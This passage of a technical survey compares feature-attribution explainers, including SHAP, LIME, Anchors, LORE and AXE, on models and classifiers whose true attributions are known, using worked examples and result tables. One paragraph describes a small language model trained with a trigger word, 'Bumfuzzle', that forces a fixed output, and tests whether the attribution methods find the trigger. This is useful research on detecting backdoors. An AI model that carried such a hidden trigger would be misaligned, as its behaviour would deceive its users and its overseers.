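The correlations look low partly because most features have a true attribution of zero and so tie for last place. On the linear dataset, a method that ranked the five useful features perfectly but gave the other 15 small, unequal scores would get a correlation of only 0.76, and AGOP-IxG and LIME come close to that. Such a method would score lower on datasets where fewer features matter, so it is safer to compare methods on the same dataset (down a column) than to compare one method's results across datasets (along a row).

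The true attribution here is the feature's value times the slope of the scoring formula, the same form as Katakam's own method. This agrees with interventional SHAP for a linear formula, but not for products. For example, with the formula $x_0x_1+x_2$, the input (1, 1, 0.8) and averages of zero, value times slope gives 1, 1 and 0.8, so $x_2$ comes last. Exact interventional Shapley values split the product between its two factors, giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so $x_2$ comes first.

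A matching form does not guarantee the best score, however, since Input×Gradient has it too and scored below SHAP on every dataset. This is probably because the reference describes the formula behind the data, while the methods describe the network. Katakam's networks classified every training example correctly, including those mislabelled by noise, so they must have learned some of the noise. A method that accurately reflects this learned noise gets a worse score, and the filter in AGOP-IxG removes much of it. Katakam excludes misclassified examples because the network may have used different features for them, but this may also be true of examples the network classified correctly.

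The choice of reference is less likely to explain LIME's poor results on the two nonlinear datasets. LIME nearly matched the best method on the linear dataset but came last on the other two, well behind SHAP, even though SHAP is no more closely related to value times slope than LIME is. LIME fits one linear function to the model's outputs around the input. The effect of $x_0$ on a product $x_0x_1$ changes sign with $x_1$, so if the neighbourhood includes both positive and negative values of $x_1$, the effects largely cancel in the fit.

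## SHAP and LIME on models whose formula is known

When the reference comes from the formula behind the data, a method can lose points because the model learned something else. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoided this by explaining models that are themselves sums of known terms:

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})=\sum_j C_j.$$

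Each term $f_j$ depends only on the features in the set $D_j$, and a term that depends on two or more features is an interaction. The ground truth is the amount $C_j$ that each term adds to the output for this input. SHAP and LIME also describe a prediction as a sum, with one score per feature, so these models should suit them better than most.

### Matching terms to scores

A formula with an interaction has no separate term for each feature, so its terms can't be matched one to one with an explainer's scores. An algorithm called MatchEffects links a term to a score whenever they share a feature. Terms and scores connected by these links, directly or through a chain, form a group, and the algorithm compares the sum of the terms with the sum of the scores in each group.

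The model is $F=2x_1+x_2x_3$, its features are independent with averages 0.5, 1 and 1, and the input is (1, 2, 3). The term $2x_1$ contributes 2 and the term $x_2x_3$ contributes 6. The features form two groups, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 1, because its term is 2 here and 1 on average. The expected value of the product is 1 when neither factor is known, 2 when only $x_2$ is known, 3 when only $x_3$ is known, and 6 when both are. Hence

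$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(2-1)+\tfrac12(6-3)=2,\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac12(3-1)+\tfrac12(6-2)=3.$$

These scores measure distance from the average, so Carmichael and Scheirer add back each group's average contribution, which is 1 for both. SHAP's sums are then 2 and 6, which match exactly.

LIME returns slopes, which are multiplied by the feature values to get contributions. A linear model fitted very close to the input has slopes of 2, 3 and 2, which give contributions of 2, 6 and 6. The second group, made up of the last two features, gets a total of 12 instead of 6 because each feature is credited with the whole product of the two.

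Partial dependence holds one feature at its value and averages the output over the others. Measured from the overall average, the three features get 1, 1 and 2. Adding back the average contribution gives the second group a total of 4. This total leaves out the extra output that arises because both factors are above average.

| | Group of $x_1$ | Group of $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own terms | 2 | 6 |
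| SHAP | 2 | 6 |
| LIME, fitted very close to the input | 2 | 12 |
| Partial dependence | 2 | 4 |

The main error measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of contributions. It is 0 if the lists point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It does not measure size, so LIME's error here is only 0.012, although its second sum is twice what it should be.

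SHAP matches perfectly because, for any model of this form, the exact interventional Shapley values in a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average, however complicated the interaction. The test therefore can't show whether SHAP divides an interaction well. Scores of 5 and 0 for $x_2$ and $x_3$ would match just as well as 2 and 3. If chains of shared features connect the whole formula, there is only one group, and any method with the right total passes. To reveal this limitation, Carmichael and Scheirer report a separate matching score, which averages the overlap between linked sets of features. In the example, the overlap is 1 for the first group and 1/2 for the second, so the score is 0.75.

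### Two thousand formulas

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some of them unused, and with interactions of two or three features. They drew each feature independently from the range −1 to 1. SHAP produced explanations for 91 per cent of the formulas, partial dependence for 82, MAPLE for 80, SHAPR for 40 and LIME for 39. Some methods failed because they evaluated formulas at points where the formulas have no real value, while MAPLE and SHAPR ran out of time or memory. Each method's average error therefore covers a different set of formulas. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew only because the large formulas it could explain were simple.

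All five methods got worse with more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. SHAP stayed closest to the ground truth. Exact Shapley values would pass, so SHAP's errors must come from computation. The KernelSHAP software sampled subsets of features and used 100 points to summarize the background data. One published failure is the formula $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$, where the average cosine distance was 0.492. All its terms fall into one group, so the failure can't come from dividing the interaction badly. Numerical problems are a more likely cause, because the logarithm has no real value when $x_1$ and $x_4$ differ in sign, and the last term grows without limit as $x_1$ approaches 0.

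SHAPR did surprisingly poorly on interactions. When features are independent, it estimates the same values as SHAP, so this too must be an estimation error.

Carmichael and Scheirer also trained additive models on real data. Some were generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and others were sums of small neural networks. The table gives average cosine distances. The last row is for a network that classifies small images of handwritten digits. Each term in that network takes a pair of pixels as input.

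| Data and model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices, neural | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk, GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk, neural | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO home credit, GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
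| FICO home credit, neural | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, neural | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

Curvature is a better explanation than interactions for LIME's error on the Boston data. Interactions can't explain most of that error, because nearly every term involved only one feature (the matching score was 0.979). If a term is $x^2$ and the input is 1, the contribution is 1, but the slope and the slope times the value are both 2. LIME and MAPLE lose points whenever a term isn't a straight line through zero, even if they estimate the slope correctly. The test therefore favors SHAP, which measures contributions in nearly the same way as the ground truth.

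The errors can still matter in practice, for example to an auditor looking for racial bias. One feature in the Boston data encodes the share of Black residents in a town. SHAP recovered how the neural model used this feature, while LIME found only the average size of its effect and MAPLE missed the effect altogether.

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier version of the study, cautions that the test can expose a bad explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

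### Why correlated inputs hurt

Correlation can create an interaction even when the formula has none. Suppose $F=x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input is (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, the expected output is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 when only $x_1$ is known, 0 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are known. The separate effects add up to 1.8 but the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is −0.8. Conditional SHAP splits the interaction equally between the features and returns 1.4 for $x_1$ and −0.4 for $x_2$, although their terms in the formula contribute 1 and 0.

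*Shapley Sets* (2023) argues that interactions can lie in the data or in the model, and that the choice of value function $v$ determines which of them Shapley values divide among the features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that when features are correlated, a single score can mix synergy (features do more together than apart) with redundancy (features carry the same information).

This probably accounts for much of the gap between SHAP and SHAPR on the Boston data, since SHAPR moves some credit to correlated features and the ground truth doesn't. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this shift can be, using four features, one of which the formula ignored. At a correlation of 0.9, knowing only the ignored feature had as large a conditional effect as knowing only any other feature.

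### One behaviour at a time

The random formulas mix many difficulties, so it is hard to tell what caused an error. XAI-Units tests them separately. Lee and colleagues paired each hand-built network with its own dataset and measured the mean squared difference between a method's scores and a reference attribution. In the interaction test, a yes-or-no feature sets the weight of a numerical one, as when salary counts differently for young and old applicants. In the cancellation test, one feature switches off another's effect, as when a normal temperature is uninformative because the patient took a fever-reducing drug.

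The table gives errors for the hand-built networks. An error of 0 is a pass. For the irrelevant features, the error is the average of their squared scores. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares activations with their values at a baseline. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features.

| Method | Weighted sum | Irrelevant features | Zero value matters | Interaction | Cancellation | Logical AND |
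|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 62.915 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |

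Every method passed the weighted-sum test, but none passed the cancellation test. Simple tests like these are useful for finding software mistakes. DeepLIFT's error of 62.915 came from a mistake in Captum, a software library of attribution methods, and fell to 0 when Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT as its inventors recommend.

Lee and colleagues say KernelSHAP did poorly because it fits a linear model to a non-linear network. That can't be the whole reason, because the same fit gives exact Shapley values for any model if it uses every subset of features. Shapley sampling estimates the same values and had about a ninth of KernelSHAP's error on cancellation. KernelSHAP probably did poorly because it sampled too few subsets.

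The differences were larger on text. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with a fixed Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". In a heavily trained version, deleting one token at a time put all the attribution on the trigger. Shapley sampling put 67 per cent there, LIME 37, KernelSHAP 14 and Integrated Gradients 4. In a more lightly trained version that kept its other abilities, no method put more than 8 per cent on the trigger.

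### How should an interaction be divided?

In the interaction test, the gradient-based methods passed and those based on Shapley values failed, but this result depends on how Lee and colleagues divided the interaction between the features. Suppose the numerical feature $x$ is 1, and its weight is 1 when the yes-or-no feature $c$ is 0 and 3 when $c$ is 1. With both features at 1, the output is 3. The reference attribution sets $x$ to 0 first, which removes the whole output, so $x$ gets 3 and $c$ gets 0. Setting $c$ to 0 first would give 2 to $c$ and 1 to $x$. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 2 to $x$ and 1 to $c$, so even exactly computed Shapley values fail this test.

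In the cancellation test, the reference removes the yes-or-no feature first. If $x$ adds 1 and $c$ cancels it, the reference gives 1 to $x$ and −1 to $c$, Shapley values are 1/2 and −1/2, and the gradient methods give 0 to both. Exact Shapley values would therefore have a quarter of the gradient methods' squared error, and the measured ratio was a little under a third. Both references are reasonable, but reversing the order in each test would have changed the scores.

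Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways of crediting a feature with an interaction. A pure effect includes none of the interaction, a partial effect includes an equal share, and a full effect includes all of it. In the earlier example, the product $x_2x_3$ exceeds its average by 5, of which 1 comes from $x_2$ alone, 2 from $x_3$ alone and 2 from their interaction.

| Effect | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ | Sum |
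|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (partial dependence) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Partial (SHAP) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Full (replacing one feature by its average) | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Each row is the correct answer to a different question. Someone who wants to know how much output would be lost without $x_2$ needs the 3 in the last row, and it doesn't matter that the scores add up to more than 5. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the scores of fourteen methods are all weighted sums of single-feature effects and interactions, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights.

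*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) uses another reference, the degree of causal responsibility. A feature's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other features that must be changed before changing this one flips the output. When A and B are both true, each has a responsibility of 1 for "A and B" and 1/2 for "A or B". Shapley values, measured from a baseline where both are false, are 1/2 for each feature in both formulas.

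A method may fail these tests because it estimates its own quantity inaccurately, or because that quantity differs from the one being tested. Simple cases, such as a weighted sum or an irrelevant feature, avoid most of this ambiguity, but nearly every method passes them.

### Scoring an attribution without a reference

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating explanations without a ground-truth attribution. It objects to benchmarks that take a linear model's weights as the right attribution for every input and compare only ranks or signs. Such a benchmark gives an explanation the same score whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) adds that this hides differences between models that predict equally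 well. The objection is sound for those benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to Carmichael and Scheirer's test, where the ground truth changes with the input and the comparison uses the sizes of the contributions.

They also object to scores that perturb the top-ranked features and record the change in output. For some perturbations, such a score measures exactly what LIME or SHAP optimizes, so it favours that method.

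Their alternative, AXE, measures how well an explanation's highest-ranked features predict the model's output. For each input, it takes the top $n$ features, finds the $k$ most similar cases in the dataset using only those features, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset. AXE needs no reference and never queries the model on artificial inputs.

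For example, Rawal and colleagues place four clusters of points around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first scores about 1 because nearly all the neighbours it leads to have an output of 1. One that ranks $x_2$ first scores about 0.5 because half of the neighbours it leads to have an output of 0.

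They then tested AXE on ten models built to mislead LIME or SHAP, each of which based its decisions on one protected attribute such as race or sex. In all ten cases, AXE scored explanations that named this attribute above those that named a decoy. One perturbation score failed in three cases and another in seven. These models are close to ideal for AXE, since a single feature determines the output and the decoys carry little information about it.

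AXE does less well when features are correlated, because an unused feature can then predict the output. Suppose the model outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive, and $x_2$ is an unused feature with a correlation of 0.8 to $x_1$, both standard normal. With plenty of data, an explanation that names $x_1$ scores 1, and one that names $x_2$ scores about 0.80, or about 0.95 if the correlation is 0.99. AXE also has trouble with interactions. If the output is 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and the features are independent and symmetric around zero, either feature alone scores 0.5, the same as an irrelevant one. The pair scores 1, so AXE has to be run with several values of $n$.

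AXE also ignores the signs of scores and uses their sizes only to pick the top $n$ features. It therefore can't show whether SHAP or partial dependence divided $x_2x_3$ properly, and its result would not change if a method reported every contribution with the wrong sign.

Methods such as LIME, which produce a small model of their own, can be tested without a reference in another way. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends checking how well this small model predicts the large model's output on fresh inputs, and notes that methods which return only scores may need another measure. But good predictions don't guarantee good attributions. Carmichael and Scheirer ranked the explainers by how accurately their summed contributions predicted the output, and the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 across datasets and models.

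On real data with an unknown model, AXE can help reject an explanation whose top features don't predict the output. It can't replace tests on known models for determining which features a model uses. Rawal and colleagues used known models to show that AXE works, because they had to know which attribute determined the decisions.

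## If-then rules against LIME and SHAP on transparent classifiers

The methods compared so far give every feature a score. A rule-based explanation instead states conditions under which the model keeps returning the same output, for example "if the applicant is a clerk who earns at most 900, deny the loan". It has no scores and can leave out unnecessary features. This makes a rule easy to apply but hard to compare with SHAP and LIME, even when the testers know exactly how the classifier works.

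### How Anchors builds a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses a weakness in LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. When LIME explains why a model rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, it may give the word "not" a positive weight. A reader could then expect "not" to also help in "not good", because the explanation doesn't show where that weight applies. The anchor for the same prediction is the pair of words "not" and "bad", and it applies only to sentences that contain both.

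Let $A$ be a set of conditions that the input $x$ satisfies. Two numbers describe it:

$$\text{prec}(A)=P_{z\sim D(\cdot|A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=P_{z\sim D}\bigl[z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr].$$

$D$ is a distribution of altered inputs, and $D(\cdot|A)$ is the same distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule $A$. Precision is the share of inputs from $D(\cdot|A)$ for which the model gives the same output as for $x$. Coverage is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95, and the best anchor is the one with the highest coverage.

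For tabular data, the software holds the features in the rule fixed and copies the others from a random row of the dataset. This breaks the correlation between fixed and unfixed features, as interventional SHAP does. When the output is 0 or 1 and the prediction is 1, precision is nearly the same as the value function $v_{\text{int}}(S)$ in the Shapley formula, except that a rule can fix a feature to a range instead of a single value.

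The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input. Each round creates new candidates by adding a single condition, then estimates their precision by querying the model. To save queries, it keeps sampling only the candidate with the best estimate and the one that could still turn out better, until it can separate them to within a tolerance of 0.1. It then draws more samples until it can determine with high confidence whether the chosen candidate's precision is above or below 0.95.

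Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten candidate rules per round because a search that kept only one could never undo a bad first choice. They return the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass.

The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature value of $x$ is an anchor, though a useless one. Anchors for borderline predictions can be nearly that long. A model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, out of twelve features.

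### How LORE reads a rule from a tree

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that generates artificial neighbours of the input, trains a small decision tree on them and extracts an if-then rule from the tree.

A genetic algorithm produces the neighbours. It begins with 500 copies of the input $x$ and, over ten generations, swaps feature values between pairs of copies and replaces some values with random ones. In each generation it favours the candidates $z$ with the highest fitness,

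$$\text{fitness}(z)=\mathbb{1}[f(z)=f(x)]+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-\mathbb{1}[z=x],$$

where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1 and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. High fitness therefore means that $z$ is close to $x$ but not identical to it, and that the model treats the two alike. A second run rewards neighbours that the model treats differently. Together the runs give 1,000 points, about half on each side of the model's decision boundary. LIME's random sampling doesn't ensure such a balance.

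LORE labels these points with the model's outputs and trains the tree on them. The rule consists of the conditions on $x$'s path from the root to a leaf. Paths that end in the opposite decision provide counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those that require the fewest changes to $x$.

LORE's tree sets the cut-off points, so incomes or ages don't have to be sorted into ranges beforehand, as they must be for Anchors. But LORE has no precision threshold. Its rule matches the tree exactly, so it describes the model only as accurately as the tree does.

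### One loan application explained four ways

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate LORE with a small decision tree for loans. Suppose this tree is the model and all applicants are adults. It denies loans to clerks aged 25 or younger who earn at most 900 and to older clerks who earn at most 1,500, and it grants all other loans. The applicant is a 22-year-old clerk who earns 800, so the model denies the loan.

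To calculate precision and coverage, suppose also that the features are independent, that half of the applicants are 25 or younger, and that half are clerks. Forty per cent of applicants earn at most 900, 40 per cent earn between 900 and 1,500, and 20 per cent earn more.

| Conditions for denial | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| age at most 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| income at most 900 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
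| clerk | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| clerk, age at most 25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| clerk, income at most 900 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| clerk, income at most 900, age at most 25 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The best anchor is "clerk, income at most 900", which has the highest coverage of the rules that pass. If LORE's tree reproduces the model exactly, LORE returns all three conditions. It includes the age condition only because the tree tests age first. The model denies loans to clerks with incomes this low at any age, so the age condition halves the coverage without increasing precision.

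For LIME, suppose each switch is on when an altered applicant falls in the same range as the real one, and the kernel is so wide that all altered applicants count equally. Each coefficient is then the denial rate with the switch on minus the rate with it off. The coefficients are 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 for job, 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33 for income, and 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 for age. The exact interventional Shapley values add up to 0.70, the difference between this denial and the average denial rate of 0.30.

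| Explanation | Job | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | clerk | at most 900 | not mentioned |
| LORE | clerk | at most 900 | at most 25 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| SHAP | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.07 |

The explanations differ most on age. A reader of LORE's rule could easily conclude that being young counted against the applicant. LIME and SHAP give age a negative score because the model is more lenient towards young clerks in general. Changing this applicant's age alone would not change the outcome, which is consistent with the anchor. LIME's scores would also be consistent with the anchor, at 1, 1 and 0, if its kernel were narrow enough to include only applicants who differ from this one in a single feature.

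None of the four explanations contains an error, so a test that marks one of them wrong assumes a particular meaning of "important".

### Guidotti's transparent classifiers

On real data, the two rule methods can differ even more. Guidotti and colleagues show one case from a German credit dataset. LORE's rule uses credit history, loan size, home ownership and the absence of other debtors, while the anchor uses credit history and loan length. Only one of the five features appears in both rules, and nobody knows which rule better describes the model.

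Riccardo Guidotti proposed a test of explanation methods in *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth* (2021). He used a generator called SENECA to create classifiers that contain their own explanation, then gave them to the explanation methods as if they were black boxes. Some of the classifiers are decision trees, so the true explanation of a prediction is a rule. Others separate the classes with a formula, which *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes as a polynomial whose terms may include sines and cosines. For these classifiers, the true importance scores are the formula's slopes at the point on the decision boundary nearest to the input.

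In Guidotti's test, the methods explain a classifier whose correct explanation is known, so the ground truth describes the model and not just the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that such untrained classifiers suit only methods that work from inputs and outputs. This limits which methods the test can evaluate, but it can still evaluate Anchors, LORE, LIME and KernelSHAP, which all work this way.

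This advantage is easy to lose. *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, a guide to the teex software library, uses Guidotti's generator to produce datasets with labels and explanations, a use he did not originally intend. Anyone who trains a new model on these labels again has a ground truth about the data, not about the new model.

### Two scales for two kinds of explanation

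In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) used these classifiers to test a new method called ILLUME. For each number of features, they generated five rule-based and five linear classifiers and explained 2,048 inputs for each.

As in the 2021 study, they compared score vectors with true score vectors and rules with true rules, so the results for the two kinds of explanation are not on the same scale. For vectors they used cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used in Carmichael and Scheirer's test, so a perfect match scores 1 and unrelated vectors score about 0. For rules they compared the lower and upper limits that each rule sets on every feature. A limit in the method's rule scores $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is its distance from the matching limit in the true rule. A limit that appears in only one of the two rules scores 0. The rule's overall score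 is the sum of these scores divided by $N$, the number of finite limits.

In the loan example, the true rule is the tree's path, with all three conditions. If we code job as a number with a single limit and let $N$ count every limit in either rule, LORE scores 1 and the anchor scores 2/3. The formula also depends on units. A rule that set the income limit at 901 instead of 900 would lose half the credit for that condition, so the features need rescaling first. Guidotti's original version used no distances and scored each comparison as all or nothing.

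The table gives cosine similarities for the classifiers with known importance scores. ILLUME trains one neural network that finds a linear transformation for each input, then fits a logistic regression to the transformed data. The last column gives results for an ordinary logistic regression fitted once to the model's outputs over the whole dataset.

| Informative + irrelevant features | LIME | SHAP | ILLUME | Logistic regression |
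|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 0.588 | 0.275 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.476 | 0.217 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.181 | 0.107 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.133 | 0.092 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.080 |

LIME did better than SHAP with four features and worse with eight. With 16 or more, neither did as well as a single regression that gives every input the same coefficients, and both scored close to what unrelated vectors would get.

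SHAP scores low partly because the test compares its values with slopes, and Shapley values are defined differently. Suppose a classifier's formula is $2x_1+x_2$ and both features average 0. The slopes are (2, 1) everywhere, but the exact Shapley values of the formula are (2, 1) at the input (1, 1) and (−2, −1) at (−1, −1). Their cosine similarity with the slopes is therefore 1 at the first input and −1 at the second. This doesn't explain why LIME's scores fell almost as far, because its coefficients are closer to slopes. ILLUME's attributions are also slopes, whereas Piaggesi and colleagues multiplied the regression's coefficients by the feature values. Some of ILLUME's lead over the regression may come from this difference.

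On the rule-based classifiers, a version of ILLUME that produces rules scored 0.531 with four features, and 0.240, 0.200 and 0.166 with 16, 32 and 64. An ordinary decision tree trained on the original features did best overall. Piaggesi and colleagues expected this, since the true explanations also come from decision trees trained on those features. ILLUME came second with 16, 32 and 64 features, so LORE and Anchors, which were in the same comparison, scored lower. Using tree paths as the reference puts Anchors at a disadvantage, because a path can include conditions that the decision doesn't need, like the age limit in the loan example. LORE doesn't have this disadvantage because it also reads its rule from a tree path, although its tree may test features in a different order from the true one.

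### Predicting the output without giving the right reason

As in Carmichael and Scheirer's test, good predictions did not guarantee correct explanations. The decision tree inside ILLUME predicted the classifier's output correctly for 71.6 per cent of inputs with four features and 70.3 per cent with 64, but its rule score fell by more than two thirds. The logistic regression's accuracy fell from 78.3 to 75.8 per cent, while its cosine similarity fell from 0.275 to 0.080.

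On real data, testers often have only the accuracy, which they call fidelity. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, measured it for nine models trained on data about income, credit and reoffending. On the income and credit data, LIME scored between 0.96 and 0.99 and LORE 0.98 throughout, while Anchors ranged from 0.62 to 0.99 and SHAP from 0.61 to 0.91. This ranking, with LIME near the top, may depend more on how fidelity was measured than on which features the models used. LIME's figures come from the same altered inputs to which it fitted its line, and SHAP doesn't produce a model that predicts outputs, so Naretto and colleagues had to build a simple one from its scores.

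### Rules that are too long

Two other tests compare Anchors' rules with a known rule and find that they are often longer than necessary. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022), each synthetic classifier is a single rule on credit data, with two, four, six or eight conditions, and the explainer should return exactly that rule. Across 1,000 such classifiers, Anchors was more likely than another method, MinSetCover, to find a rule consistent with the classifier, but most of its rules contained redundant conditions. The paper's own genetic algorithm always found the exact rule when the classifier had few conditions, but 11 per cent of its rules were inconsistent with the classifier when there were eight.

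*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) used data in which the important features depend strongly on each other. Rules had an average length of 10 for Anchors and 2 for Sufficient Rules, the paper's own method. Anchors found 80 per cent of the relevant features, but 48 per cent of the features it named were irrelevant. Sufficient Rules found all of the relevant features, and 3 per cent of those it named were irrelevant. The tests in both papers were designed to show the strengths of a new method, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other data, although the error was in the same direction in both.

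One likely cause is that the search adds conditions but never removes them, so a condition that looked useful in the first round stays in the rule even if later ones make it unnecessary. Sampling noise can also push the search towards a different condition on each run. Guidotti and colleagues explained the same cases ten times and measured how much the sets of features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a support vector machine classifier trained on the German credit data, the average overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. On data about reoffending, the two were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.70.

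### Whether to penalise a rule for being short

Testers can compare rules and score vectors directly by reducing each to a set of features. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) does this for LIME and Anchors. Each of its synthetic datasets has 48 features and 10,000 cases. Different formulas determine the labels for different groups of cases, and the dataset records which features determined each label. Moustafa trained an ordinary model on each of 4,082 of these datasets and picked 11 datasets that range from easy to hard for the model.

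Moustafa scores each explanation on three measures. Completeness is the share of the true features that the explanation names, conciseness penalises wrong features, and sensitivity compares the order of the features with the true order. He defines conciseness both as the share of named features that are correct and as 1 minus the false positive rate, but these can give very different scores. If two of the 48 features matter and an explanation names those two and three others, the first definition gives 0.40 and the second 0.93. The second hardly penalises a long explanation because so many of the features are irrelevant.

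In preliminary results, Moustafa reports that LIME and Anchors scored differently and that the difficulty of the data can affect their scores. Moustafa publishes no figures, so the benchmark doesn't yet show which method is better. The benchmark's ground truth also describes the labels, not the trained model.

Completeness is a questionable measure for rules because which method does better depends on what counts as the true explanation, even when the model and the rules stay the same. If the true explanation of the loan decision is the tree's path, the anchor includes two of the three features and LORE's rule includes all three. If it is the set of features that would change this decision when altered alone, the anchor includes exactly the right features and one of LORE's three conditions is wrong.

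A rule can also be short because any one of several conditions is enough for the model's decision. Suppose a bank rejects anyone who has defaulted before or has no income, and an applicant meets both conditions. The anchor "has defaulted before" guarantees the rejection, yet its completeness is 1/2. A fairer test would accept any rule that is sufficient and has no unnecessary conditions. Testers would have to list all such rules for each case, which is practical only for small classifiers.

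A short rule loses much less on cosine similarity than on completeness, because cosine similarity gives most of its weight to the largest scores. Suppose the true importance scores of five features are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a rule names only the top two. Its completeness is 0.50, because it names two of the four relevant features. If we turn the rule into a vector with a 1 for each named feature and a 0 for the rest, its cosine similarity with the true scores is 0.90, almost as high as the 0.91 for a rule that names all four.

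Measures that compare how methods rank features do not fit if-then rules, because a rule's conditions have no order. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) uses a test designed for SHAP and LIME on documents that combine human and machine text. A method scores a hit if the source of its top-ranked word, human or machine, matches the detector's verdict. Anchors needed a separate version of the test, because an anchor has no top-ranked word and may spread over several sentences. Both versions can check an explanation only against where each word came from, since nobody knows which words the detector relied on.

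Another way to judge explanations is by how well people can predict the model's output from them, which doesn't penalise a rule for leaving features out. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 26 students one explanation of an income model and asked them to predict its output for new people or answer "I don't know". With an anchor, the students made a prediction in 43.1 per cent of cases, and all of these predictions were right. With LIME, they made one in 89.2 per cent of cases, and 68.3 per cent were right.

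This comparison favours rules because LIME doesn't define where its explanations apply. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who trusted LIME only when its prediction was confident enough to match the precision of Anchors. LIME then covered about twice as many people as Anchors on the income data, but fewer than half as many on loan data.

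## Shapley values and sufficient feature sets in classifiers small enough to check exactly

If a classifier has only a few yes-or-no features, a computer can check every possible input and list every rule that guarantees a prediction. Testers then don't have to pick one tree path or formula as the true explanation. A group of logicians used such classifiers to argue that Shapley values can mislead even when computed exactly.

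### Minimal sufficient sets

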